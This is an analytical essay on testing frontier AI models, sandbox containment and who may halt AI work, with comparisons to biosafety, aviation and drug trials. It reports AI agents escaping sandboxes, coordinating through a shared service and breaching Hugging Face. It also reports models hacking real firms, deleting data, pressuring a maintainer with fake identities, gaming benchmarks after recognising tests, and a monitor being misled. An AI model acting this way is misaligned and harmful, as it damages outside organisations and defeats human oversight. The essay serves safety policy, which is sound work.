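The rule of three requires independent tests, and 3,000 runs of similar tasks are not independent. Suppose a developer runs each of 30 tasks 100 times, and two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. If none of them failed, the developer could conclude only that the failure rate is below roughly 5 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent.

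Developers' published results often have this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero success. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic and Google counted tasks and gave the model up to 30 attempts at each. Counting a task as solved after one success is a sensible way to detect an ability, but the number of tasks can't simply be used as n in the rule of three.

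Anthropic rejected one of its own results partly for this reason. In October 2025 it tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The tests were many variants of only three scenarios, and the model often remarked that it was being tested. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said it didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations.

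### Models that recognise tests

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The paper treats these figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because it asked them directly.

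Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers studied whether six models respected warnings, both in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and 5 to 23 per cent of real cases. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but only 23 per cent when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, which gave them reason to distrust the warning. The match between test and real cases was approximate, but the result shows that recognising a test can make a model look worse than it is.

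Other measurements point the opposite way. In simulated robot tasks for *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that invited cheating. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the findings tentative. If they hold up, a test that worked on one model may fail on the next.

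These experiments measured how models behave, not what they can do. For a capability threshold, the worry is that a model might recognise a hacking test and fail on purpose, and none of the experiments looked for that. Recognising a test can also inflate a score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and used that knowledge to get around the measurement.

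Kaur points out that test results are also less independent when a model can recognize tests. If a model follows one strategy whenever it detects a test, thousands of clean results mostly measure that strategy, and running more of the same tests doesn't help. OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by basing them on failures it observed during internal use, and reports that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in practice. But a developer can collect such failures only after giving a model real access.

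### Tests that are too weak or too easy

A low score may mean only that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. Even in Li and colleagues' simple task, some models' scores fell by up to 8 percentage points when the researchers used one fixed set of questions for every model instead of choosing the best set for each. Hacking tests leave far more room for such mistakes, because the result depends on the tools, the instructions and how long the model may work.

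Skilled testers can provide more evidence than many extra tests. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that would draw harmful output from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the procedure is tried once and draws no harmful output, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark for a 1-in-1,000 failure would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

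A test can also be too easy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

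Both Astra models are now at the test's ceiling, so their success rates can't show which is more capable or by how much. A developer who had planned to halt at 3 successes in 10 would also have had no warning, because the success rate went from zero with one model to 100% with the next.

The result may overstate the danger. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI intended, and that the network had no security staff to respond to an attack. But AISI thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, so it treats them as a minimum for what the models can do.

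### Weighing false alarms against misses

Any trigger will sometimes stop safe work and sometimes let dangerous work continue. Suppose a developer gives a model ten attempts at a hacking task. A dangerous model would succeed in 30 per cent of attempts and a harmless one in 5 per cent. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. An unnecessary halt costs $10 million. The last two columns show the average cost of errors under each trigger, depending on how much it costs to miss a dangerous model. All the inputs are invented.

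| Halt after | Chance of halting a harmless model | Chance of missing a dangerous one | Average cost if a miss costs $1 billion | Average cost if a miss costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success or more | 40% | 3% | $6.4 million | $3.8 million |
| 2 or more | 9% | 15% | $15.7 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 or more | 1% | 38% | $38.4 million | $2.0 million |

If a miss costs $1 billion, the developer should halt after a single success, even though this would stop 40 per cent of harmless models. In general, it should halt whenever the probability of danger exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Here that threshold is $10 million divided by $1,010 million, or about 1 per cent. One success in ten attempts lowers the probability of danger from 10 to 4 per cent, because a dangerous model would usually succeed more often, but 4 per cent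 is still well above the threshold.

The choice of trigger also depends on whose losses count. Hospitals and other victims of an attack might bear most of the $1 billion loss, while the developer loses $50 million. A developer that considered only its own losses would wait for a second success before stopping, and would miss a dangerous model five times as often.

More testing makes both errors less likely. With 40 attempts and a trigger of six successes, each error would happen about 1 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 40 such runs would cost less than $7,000. But these would all be runs of the same test, and building different tests takes much longer.

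### When danger can't be ruled out

Some developers act before they have proof of danger. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical level. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

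A developer can turn this principle into a numerical rule by comparing the threshold with the top of the confidence interval instead of the best estimate. If the threshold is a 50 per cent success rate, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has crossed it, because the interval extends to 65 per cent, while a model that succeeds in 30 of 100 has not, because the interval ends at 40 per cent. This gives the developer a reason to test more, since a small test can't clear the model. Under a rule based on the best estimate, a company that hoped to avoid a halt might prefer a small and inconclusive test.

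The developer would have to choose the confidence level beforehand, or it could always decide afterwards that it had ruled out enough. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for a model that recognised the test or testers who failed to bring out its full ability, so the developer would need to add a margin for these.

The principle is hard to apply once models reach the ceiling of the hardest test. No result on Zero Energy can now rule out that a model is much more capable than the test requires. A developer relying on Zero Energy would have to treat each new model that solved it as possibly past the next threshold until someone built a harder test, and Zero Energy took five months to build.

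## Containment during internal testing

A developer that can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability has to run the model to learn more, and it may do harm while it runs. Scientists who study deadly viruses have the same difficulty. They rely on containment, which means physical, technical and procedural barriers that keep a hazard from escaping, and before anyone opens a sample, they decide how strong those barriers must be. AI developers adopted much of this practice in 2026, mostly after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

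### Matching the barrier to the microbe

US laboratories follow *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. It describes four biosafety levels, each adding precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Hazard | Example | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Basic hygiene, a sink and a door |
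| 2 | Causes disease of moderate severity | *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, special training, and ventilated cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled | Tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, and cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment, and could infect staff through the air | Marburg virus | An isolated zone, sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply, filtered exhaust, and a shower on leaving |

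The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, staff could run routine diagnostic tests at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. They must also check that a level 3 laboratory's airflow and other safeguards work before they first use it, and again every year.

If a new microbe is closely related to one that requires level 4, the manual requires scientists to handle it at level 4 until they have enough data to justify a lower level.

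Drug factories grade containment by how much of a substance workers may safely breathe in. Suppose a new cancer drug starts to affect the body at a dose of 1 mg a day. A toxicologist might divide this by a safety factor of 1,000, which leaves 1 microgram. A worker breathes about 10 cubic metres of air in a shift, so the limit would be 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre.

The company then looks up the limit in a set of bands. Schemes differ, but above 100 micrograms per cubic metre ordinary ventilation is often enough. Between 10 and 100, the company adds extraction where dust escapes. Between 1 and 10, workers transfer the powder through closed equipment. Below 1, as with this drug, they handle it through gloves built into a sealed box. Companies commonly put a new compound in a fairly strict band until they have better data. They also test the equipment beforehand by running a harmless powder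 such as lactose through it and measuring how much gets out.

### Keeping test flights away from people

Flight testers can't enclose an aircraft, so they keep people away from it. US rules allow flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Test teams carry only the crew the flight needs. A chase aircraft often flies alongside so that its crew can spot damage the test pilots can't see and warn them of other traffic.

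Rockets carry a system that can destroy them or cut their engines if they go off course. The rocket in the earlier launch example would have hurt 0.05 people on average if it had broken up over the island. For a failure that serious, US rules require 95 per cent confidence that the destruct system will work at least 999 times in 1,000. Showing this through complete trials alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, by the rule of three, so companies rely on engineering analysis and component tests.

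Even a destruct system that fires correctly may be too slow. In April 2023, on the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, the charges went off but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The rocket was over the sea and hurt no one, and SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight.

### A leaking drain and a live sample

The Pirbright site in Surrey, England, housed a government-funded animal health institute and a vaccine maker, Merial. Both worked with live foot-and-mouth virus, which rarely infects people but spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. The site operated under Britain's strictest containment category for animal diseases. Waste water from both organisations flowed through shared drains to a treatment plant that was supposed to kill any remaining virus.

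In August 2007 the disease appeared on a nearby farm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that live virus had probably leaked from damaged drains during heavy rain, and that construction lorries had then carried contaminated mud off the site. For several years the organisations had discussed replacing the pipes without settling who would pay. The disease reached eight farms and cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry more than £100 million, according to an official review led by Iain Anderson.

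In June 2014 the CDC sent out anthrax samples without adequately checking that the bacteria were dead. Staff in one of its level 3 laboratories prepared the samples for colleagues in lower-level laboratories, who would be working without protection against live anthrax. The level 3 staff treated the bacteria with acid, saw no growth on their test plates after 24 hours and sent the samples out. The plates should have gone into a steriliser, but its door stuck, so a scientist left them in the incubator for another week, and bacteria grew on one of them. Dozens of staff took antibiotics as a precaution, and none fell ill.

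The CDC's investigation found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work and had not confirmed that its method killed anthrax. It had also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked. On 11 July the CDC's director, Tom Frieden, stopped all transfers of biological material out of the agency's level 3 and 4 laboratories. He let transfers resume one laboratory at a time, after a review of each one's procedures.

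The reviews reduced the danger but didn't remove it. In December 2014 a laboratory that had already resumed transfers sent Ebola samples to one with a lower biosafety level, and the CDC later found that staff had probably mixed up live and inactivated material. The technician who handled the samples didn't become ill.

### Containment for an AI model

An AI developer normally tests a model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the model's programs can access. The sandbox may run inside a virtual machine, which separates it from the physical computer, and firewalls can cut the test computers off from the internet. Monitoring software tracks what the model does and, in some systems, the reasoning it writes down. The developer also limits which staff can access the weights, to guard against theft. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it also limited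 how fast data could leave its systems, so that copying a large file of weights would take longer and be easier to notice.

The nearest thing to biosafety levels is a scale from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends level 2 for a model that could give hackers substantial help and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

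RAND's scale concerns people trying to steal model weights. A model that is already inside a company's systems and has permission to run code poses a different threat. A company could protect its weights well and still leave a test environment connected to the internet.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In spring 2026 OpenAI's sandboxes had many gaps of this kind. Some had no direct internet access, but the models in them could still reach a shared service that supplied approved software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that accidentally received a task on 8 May that was impossible because the files it needed were online. The agent tried to get through the sandbox's barrier to fetch them. Within days, agents were using the shared service to leave each other messages asking for missing files. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and around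 that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and decided the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline and repaired the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

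The agents were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used an account at another company and a computer belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs as intermediate points for the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

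Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut off access on 13 July, as Dubach recounts. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after they had lost access.

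By then agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, cut its research sandboxes off from outside networks, and locked away the weights of the main model involved and closely related models. It reported on 23 July that all work with this family of models had stopped, but found another copy still in use on 29 July. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so safety checks tied to release would not have caught the problem.

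OpenAI's early fixes failed because they addressed only the specific weaknesses the agents had used. The agents still had access to a shared service and a reason to probe it.

### Breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in incidents that began in April. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

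| Model | What it reached | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | Broke in after it had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data, some of which it deleted | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database, using credentials stolen by malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems | Kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
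| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

None of these models had to defeat a barrier. Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, and neither company had checked it properly. The CDC had similarly assumed that its anthrax was dead, and at Pirbright two organisations shared a drain that neither had repaired.

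Two of the first three affected organisations told Anthropic they had not detected the activity either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office criticised the company for missing the earliest of those three incidents for about three months. The January incident took about seven months to find. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, including many from training, and found no other case as serious.

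Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection was still the easiest thing to fix, but a developer can't rely on a model to stop when someone has left a gap in containment by mistake.

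The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. The model created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's review found it very difficult to stop the model from pursuing the attack, even by telling it that the people involved were real. A firewall would not have helped much, because the model was using a connection it had permission to use.

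Meta, too, has said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported.

### OpenAI's second escape

On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation through a configuration error and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later (BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

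Monitoring had improved since the spring, when agents used the internet for weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. But the barrier had failed again, two months after the company began rebuilding it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

### What the two companies now require

After the July breach, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code. It also set out to design its networks so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet. The strictest controls apply to Astra and to all hacking-related work. According to OpenAI's November account of its safeguards, the research systems it rebuilt after the breach cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and frontier models now train without live internet access.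 The company also regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

OpenAI monitors all RL training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If it detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also says developers should document their safeguards before they continue any frontier RL run.

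Anthropic's rules focus on testing, where its containment had failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and says the company follows them too. Hacking tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should confirm this before each evaluation. They should also check that the task is possible, because a model that can't solve a task is more likely to look for a way around it. The instructions should tell the model that it must not use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. A monitor should end the run if the model goes outside its permitted targets.

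Before the real test, Anthropic wants testers to ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The dangerous model itself is the best test of the barrier because a weaker model may miss a gap that a stronger one would find. AI developers therefore have no harmless substitute like lactose, which drug factories can use to check their equipment because its dust leaks in much the same way as drug dust.

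Monitors can also fail. Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the earlier incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

### A hazard that looks for the gap

The Pirbright virus escaped by accident, because the pipes were broken, the rain was heavy and lorries happened to drive through the mud. A capable model, by contrast, may try one route after another until something works, even without malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the July attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

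Extra barriers provide much less protection if a model can keep its progress between test runs. Suppose a sandbox has three barriers, and in any run a model has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each one. If it must pass all three in the same run, its chance is one in a million, and the chance of an escape in 3,000 runs is about 0.3 per cent. But if each run can start where an earlier one left off, the model will need about 300 runs on average to escape, and an escape within 3,000 runs is practically certain.

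OpenAI's agents built on each other's work by sharing passwords and tools. On 19 July, a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. In the invented example, a fourth barrier would raise the average only from 300 runs to 400. Wiping the environment after every run and keeping agents from communicating would help far more.

A containment failure during training can also make later escapes more likely. OpenAI trained the main model in the July attack while agents had unintended access to the internet and to each other's messages. In some training tasks, models earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which reinforces that behavior.

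The July breach happened during a test meant to measure how good the models were at hacking. If a developer strengthens containment only after such a test confirms a dangerous ability, the model may already have used that ability to escape. OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies once a model "reaches a Critical capability threshold", so the company could wait for confirmation before applying it, but it didn't wait with Astra. The biosafety manual likewise requires stronger containment for close relatives of level 4 microbes without waiting for confirmation that they are as dangerous.

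Developers could by default start each new frontier model in the strongest containment they have, and relax it only after tests show that the model doesn't need it. Forecasts based on smaller models are too unreliable to justify starting with weaker containment.

This would sometimes mean containing a harmless model too strictly. OpenAI says its new controls have brought great cost and delay to frontier research. Some tests also need the live internet to be realistic, and a model may more easily recognise a sealed environment as a test. But strict containment usually lets work continue, so using it unnecessarily does less harm than halting unnecessarily. Suppose strict containment costs $1 million and would prevent an escape costing $1 billion. By the same reasoning as for false alarms, it is worthwhile if the chance of such an escape is above about 0.1 per cent.

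OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). As in biosafety, the safeguards would be in place before the hazard. The company suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which a developer can conveniently measure without giving the model any tools. But two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in hacking ability, so the developer would need a wide safety margin.

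Sometimes no available containment will be strong enough. A university without a level 4 laboratory can't study Marburg virus, however careful its staff are. Similarly, if a developer's current models can escape its best sandbox, the developer should not start training a more capable model with access to tools until it has built a better sandbox.

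## Who can stop the work, and what allows it to restart

Stopping is hard for people whose job is to keep the work going. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the pipeline they shared with it, and some of that oil fed the fire. Their managers knew about the explosion but were reluctant to shut down production without approval from shore.

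Many hazardous workplaces now let anyone stop a dangerous job but let only a few people restart it. In drug trials, a regulator can also order a halt. Since July 2026 OpenAI has given staff and software more power to stop a model, but it has published less about the evidence it needs to restart one.

### Stop-work authority

Stop-work authority is a worker's recognised right to stop a task without asking permission if it seems dangerous. The US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, made it compulsory in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), three years after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers.

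Under the current section 250.1930 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, everyone on the facility, including contractors, may stop work or refuse a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The company must not punish them for it. Anyone who receives an order to stop must obey immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure it stops safely.

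Restarting work is harder than stopping it. Each facility has one person with "ultimate work authority", and everyone must know at all times who that is. Work may resume only when that person decides the danger is over, and someone must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

The Department of Energy, whose contractors run the US nuclear weapons laboratories, has a narrower rule (10 CFR 851.20). Workers may refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it could soon kill or seriously injure them and that there is no time to report it in the usual way. They may also stop work that exposes employees to serious hazards, if they do so in a "justifiable and responsible manner". Jefferson Lab, one of the department's physics laboratories, has a broader policy. Its *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* gives everyone the authority to stop work when conditions "appear to pose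 a hazard".

In a military flying exercise, anyone, however junior, can say "knock it off", and everyone then stops manoeuvring and works out what is wrong. Flight-test teams have adopted the same convention and often extend it to the engineers on the ground who watch the data. A fixed phrase is useful because nobody can mistake it for a comment. The G650 team might have found such a phrase harder to dismiss than their colleague's remarks that the nose was high.

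AI developers could copy most of this, but a requirement for imminent danger would work badly for them. When an OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages to each other in May 2026, nobody could have shown that anyone was about to get hurt, but Jefferson Lab's wording would still have let the team stop the work.

### Why workers keep quiet

The Deepwater Horizon crew had stop-work authority under company policy. On the day of the explosion, a pressure test to check that the well was sealed gave abnormal readings. The crew explained the readings as harmless and carried on. A month earlier, consultants from Lloyd's Register had interviewed workers on the rig, and *The New York Times* later reported that only about half felt they could report risky situations without reprisal.

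In August 2012 staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, spent more than two hours dealing with a leaking pipe while the plant kept running. The pipe then burst and surrounded 19 workers with flammable vapour, though all escaped. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, said people in such situations don't stop the work because they think the decision belongs to someone more senior, don't want to cause a delay, or fear punishment.

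In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) asked 1,751 crew members at a European airline about occasions when they should have raised a safety concern. They had kept silent about half the time. Fear of punishment was one reason, but many wanted to stay on good terms with their colleagues.

The best evidence on how often people obey a stopping rule comes from aircraft landings, because flight recorders capture violations that nobody reports. Airlines typically require pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft isn't at the right speed, height and alignment by a set point. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, found that crews who didn't meet these limits landed anyway about 97 per cent of the time. Many pilots and managers considered the limits unrealistic, and airlines rarely followed up when crews ignored them.

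Nearly all these landings end safely, so pilots learn that they can ignore the rule. AI researchers will probably learn the same lesson from false alarms. Someone who has let twenty suspicious runs continue without harm will find it hard to believe the next one is dangerous.

Toyota makes it easier for workers to speak up by not asking them to be certain. A worker on the assembly line who notices a problem only has to pull a cord to call a team leader. The line then stops unless the two of them resolve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station.

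### Two outside checks on a drug trial

A drug trial's data monitoring committee can usually only recommend a halt to the sponsor, the company that runs the trial. Under US federal regulations (21 CFR 312.56), a sponsor that determines that its drug poses an "unreasonable and significant risk" must end the studies that create the risk as soon as possible, and within five working days. It must also tell the FDA, the ethics boards and every doctor who has ever taken part, and account for all remaining stocks of the drug.

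The five days begin when the sponsor makes this determination, so a sponsor that keeps analysing ambiguous results isn't late. Five days would also be far too long for AI, since the attack on Hugging Face was over in about three.

Without waiting for the sponsor, the FDA can issue a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed study or suspends one in progress. During a hold, no new patients may join the study, and those already in it should stop taking the drug unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. Under FDA guidance, a hold can be complete or partial.

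In phase 1, the main grounds for a hold are:

- the volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk;
- the doctors running the study are not qualified;
- the information given to those doctors is misleading, wrong or seriously incomplete;
- the sponsor has not provided enough information to assess the risk.

In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also stop a study whose design clearly can't achieve its aims. For AI, the most useful ground for stopping work is insufficient information. The FDA doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous, because the sponsor has to supply enough evidence to judge the risks.

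Before imposing a hold, the FDA normally tries to settle the matter with the sponsor, but it can skip this step if patients are in immediate and serious danger. An official can impose the hold by telephone with a brief reason, but the FDA must explain it fully in writing within 30 days. The sponsor can appeal. The FDA can also terminate the whole research programme at once if continuing it would put people in immediate and substantial danger.

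Holds are fairly common. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) found that the FDA had put on hold about 9 per cent of some 1,400 applications to test new drugs that it received in a single year. The length of a hold varies widely, even for the same event. On 6 September 2020 AstraZeneca paused trials of its COVID-19 vaccine worldwide because a British volunteer had developed neurological symptoms. British trials resumed six days later, after an independent committee and the national regulator reviewed the case, but the FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October.

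A sponsor may start its first clinical trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA objects. After a hold, the FDA is supposed to answer a complete request to resume within 30 days, but the trial stays stopped if the FDA misses that deadline. This difference makes sense because a hold means that someone has already found a reason for concern.

### Who can stop a model

OpenAI has published the most detail about who can stop its models during development.

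| Who | Power to stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Can pause a session in which staff are using a model | The user can continue if the alarm seems false |
| On-call safety, security and research teams | Expected to pause an activity after a top-priority alert | They first have up to 30 minutes to show that the alert is false |
| Safety Advisory Group | Can recommend a halt | Cannot order one |
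| Company leadership | Can halt anything | Also answers for schedules and revenue |
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Can halt a release | Its published power concerns release, not training |

The rule for on-call teams most resembles Toyota's cord, because OpenAI expects them to pause unless they can prove the alert false. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying finding by its monitors, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to respond. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors detect it.

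BusinessToday reported that OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if the team had taken its full half hour to respond, it could have paused the run more than 29 hours before the breach.

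The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI ran it on an attack it had already studied in detail. The replay also measured only how quickly the alert arrived, not how people would have responded. In the real incident, staff had an alert in June and let the test continue. The new rule would have made that harder to justify. But in any test of hacking ability, on-call staff will see many alerts for behaviour that looks normal, and they may become quick to dismiss them as false alarms.

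An hour may also become too long to wait before pausing. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours to break through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, and later models will probably be faster. It would be safer to pause first and investigate afterwards. Suppose a run costs $1 million a day and missing a real escape costs $10 million. A 30-minute pause would cost about $21,000, so pausing immediately is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 0.2 per cent.

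For models that staff use in their own work, OpenAI has a monitor that can pause a session and prompt the user to examine what happened. The user can continue if the alarm was false. This is probably reasonable for minor problems, but it lets someone who wants the task finished decide whether to restart. On an oil platform, the person in charge of the whole facility makes that decision.

Authority is less clearly defined above these teams. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions at each stage of development, and that the board committee may oversee them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that this committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. That power, like other checks tied to release, would not have helped in July.

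A board's power can also be weaker in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week of his dismissal.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Neither company has published a rule that lets any employee stop a training run and requires everyone else to comply until a named person lifts the halt. For outside checks, the policies that METR compared include only intentions to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

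### Protection for people who object

A right to stop work is of little use if using it ends a worker's career. The offshore and Department of Energy rules both forbid reprisals, but someone still has to decide whether a worker's fear was justified. Under another Department of Energy rule, which appears in CustomsMobile's *Reasonable fear of serious injury*, the test is whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have seen a substantial risk of a serious accident. The rule also protects employees who refuse work because they lack the training to do it safely. Under this test, workers can be protected even if they turn out to be wrong, which is essential if they are to report uncertain dangers.

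AI companies have a poor history of protecting staff who speak out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released former staff from it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches and protection from retaliation for doing so.

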